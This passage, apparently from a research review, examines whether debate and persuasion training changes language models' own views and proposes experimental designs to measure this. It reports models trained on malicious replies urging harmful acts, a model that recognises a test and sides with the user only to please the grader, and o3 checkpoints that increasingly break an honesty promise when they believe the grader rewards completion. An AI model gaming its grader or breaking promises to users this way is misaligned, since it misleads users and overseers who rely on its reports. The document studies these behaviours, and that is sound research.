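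Chang and colleagues compared this training with two other ways of changing the model. The first, called steering, adjusted the model's internal activity while it wrote, without changing its weights. They steered it toward traits such as evil or sycophancy, and along a direction built from examples of persuasion, but none of these consistently increased persuasion attempts. The second was training on malicious replies, which raised attempts to 70% for conspiracy theories and 82% for harmful acts but lowered them to 6% for harmless facts. They do not report training a model on the same claims with balanced replies, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the persuasive content and how much from fine-tuning on short texts about disputed claims.

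### Changed views or a changed style?

The published replies show that the trained model became more opinionated. When a user saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, the original model's reply covered the merits of both, while the trained model's reply firmly stated that fresh juice tastes better. On abortion, the original model's reply weighed both sides, while the trained model's reply disagreed with the user.

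A change in the model's style of reply fits the evidence better than a change in its views. Every training example was an argument for a given claim, and every simulated user in the test doubted the claim being discussed. A habit of supporting whatever claim came up, or of contradicting the user, would therefore raise the attempt rate.

Training on persuasion made the model try more often to persuade people of both true facts and conspiracy theories. Either habit would produce both increases, whereas a change in the model's views would have to make it more accurate and more conspiratorial at the same time. By contrast, the model trained on malicious replies stopped defending true facts.

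One of the few replies in favor of a harmful act also looks like a habit. The user had said that kidnapping and torturing someone was wrong. The trained model called this view "deeply troubling", then agreed that kidnapping was illegal and immoral, but suggested that it might sometimes be necessary. If training had made the model favor kidnapping, it probably would not have called it immoral.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by changing the user. Suppose the original model rejects a claim. The explanations predict the following replies after training:

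| What the training changed | User doubts the claim | User believes the claim | Neutral question with both options |
|---|---|---|---|
| It states its old views more firmly | Argues against it | Argues against it | Rejects it |
| It contradicts the user | Argues for it | Argues against it | Rejects it |
| It supports any claim under discussion | Argues for it | Argues for it | Rejects it |
| It now accepts the claim | Argues for it | Argues for it | Accepts it |

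Chang and colleagues tested only the situation in the second column. Their conspiracy results make it unlikely that the model was just stating its old views more firmly, but don't distinguish between the other three explanations. Their measure also ignores arguments against a claim, so the rate for controversial issues could have stayed almost unchanged even if many replies became more one-sided against the claim.

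Dalmiere and colleagues used the same Anthropic collection, but in their training prompt they openly asked for a more persuasive version of the user's text. Researchers could test whether this open request limits the spread of the new style by training one model with it and another without it, then asking both the same neutral questions. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, an open request limited the effects of insecure code.

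### Why a direct question can mislead

A position measured with a single question may depend on the wording, as the 155 discarded questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* show. Discarding them makes the remaining positions more reliable but removes the questions on which training might most easily change an answer. Researchers could keep the unstable questions and report separately how often their answers change.

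Banning neutral answers and refusals may force a model to invent a position, but allowing them can distort comparisons. Suppose that before training, a model refuses 40 of 100 factual questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right. After training, it gives the same 60 answers and also answers the 40 it had refused, getting 20 of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers falls from 90% to 74%, even though its original answers haven't changed. Researchers should therefore compare the model on the same questions and count refusals separately.

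Models also tend to agree with the person they are talking to. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o kept its correct stance in 27.32% of cases after three rounds of misleading persuasion. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026), Huang, Kwak and An trained models to resist persuasion and raised the robustness of Mistral 7B from 35.7% to 79.3%. Debate training might also change how easily a model is persuaded without changing the answer it gives when nobody pushes back.

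The way a study asks for a model's position can affect the result. Huang and colleagues found that asking models to state their confidence made them give in sooner. To check a model's position during a conversation, they asked a separate yes-or-no question and read the probabilities of the two answers, because a model may reject an argument in words and still change its answer. They left this exchange out of the conversation so that it could not affect later turns. The model still had the persuasive messages in its context when it answered, so a test for lasting effects also needs a new conversation.

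Even in a new conversation, a model trained on thousands of prompts that contain a story, a question and two options may treat another prompt in that format as a request to argue. To check for this, researchers would need to ask the same question in different formats, including an ordinary chat message with no labeled options. If training changes the answer only in the debate-like format, it has taught the model a role that certain cues trigger. If training changes the answer in every format, its effect is much broader.

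A capable model may also recognize that someone is testing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes examples in which models notice a conflict between what a user wants and what the grader (the automated process that scores their work) rewards. One model sides with the user, but its reasoning shows that it does so because it expects the grader to reward that choice.

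### Testing saved versions from one training run

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI avoided this problem by changing what the model believed about its grader. They studied reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards instead of on what users or developers want. They did not study debaters, but their method could be adapted to debate training.

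They used saved versions, or checkpoints, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they did the following:

1. They made two copies of the model.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
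3. They trained the other copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

The difference between the copies shows how much the model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
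|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. If they mentioned only the grader's preference for a certain coding style, a helpful model might assume that users share it and adopt the style for their sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this inference in early experiments. They also tested conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. In their coding tests, the average gap in those cases changed little during training, while the models increasingly sided with the grader in conflicts that involved it. This suggests that the training made them more sensitive to the grader in particular rather than to any stated preference.

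The o3 results come from only one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The models also did not always recall the documents when they were relevant. Højmark and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested, which were mostly coding.

The use of checkpoints is the simplest part of the design to adapt. Researchers could save several versions of the model during debate training and ask each the same questions in new conversations. A change that grows steadily from one checkpoint to the next is less likely to be noise.

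They would also need a second run to show that debate caused the change, because any further training might affect a model's answers. The second run could use the same questions and the same number of steps, but reward correct answers instead of success with a judge. If D₀ and D₁ are the debater's direct accuracy before and after training, and C₀ and C₁ are the comparison model's, the effect of using debate is:

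(D₁ − D₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

If both models start at 80%, and the debater falls to 74% while the comparison model falls to 78%, the effect is −6 − (−2) = −4 points. The same subtraction works for the share of answers that changed.

The invented documents could then test whether the debater had learned to write for a judge even when none is present, which direct questions might miss. One copy of each checkpoint would learn that debate judges favor confident answers while users want answers that admit uncertainty, and the other would learn the reverse. If later checkpoints increasingly followed the judges' supposed preference in ordinary chats, the debater would have learned this habit. Its factual answers might be as accurate as before, so an accuracy test alone would not detect the change.

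### The defense of not asking

The researchers who trained debaters had reasons not to ask the models for their own positions. They wanted to know whether debates lead judges to better answers, and a debater's own opinion matters little for that purpose. Arguing for an openly assigned side also doesn't imply that the speaker believes it, so asking the debater directly would not expose any insincerity. And if a model argues both sides equally often, any effect on its own answer may cancel out.

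This defends the debates themselves well, but it doesn't cover what happens to the model afterward. A developer may use the trained model to answer questions without a debate, as Irving and colleagues intended, and its users will take those answers as sincere. Researchers can also learn whether the pulls toward each side cancel out only by asking the model for its own position.

The omission does not matter for the best-of-N experiments, which left the weights unchanged. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small research model that few people would want as an assistant, but anyone who wants to use their method on a larger model would need to know its side effects. The omission matters more in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, because they present debate as a way to train models whose answers people will use. Their measure of proposal accuracy partly fills this gap, but only for mathematics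 and under a debate prompt.

The defense is weakest for models trained to change people's opinions, because those studies have no judge to help and the audience may not know the model is playing a role.
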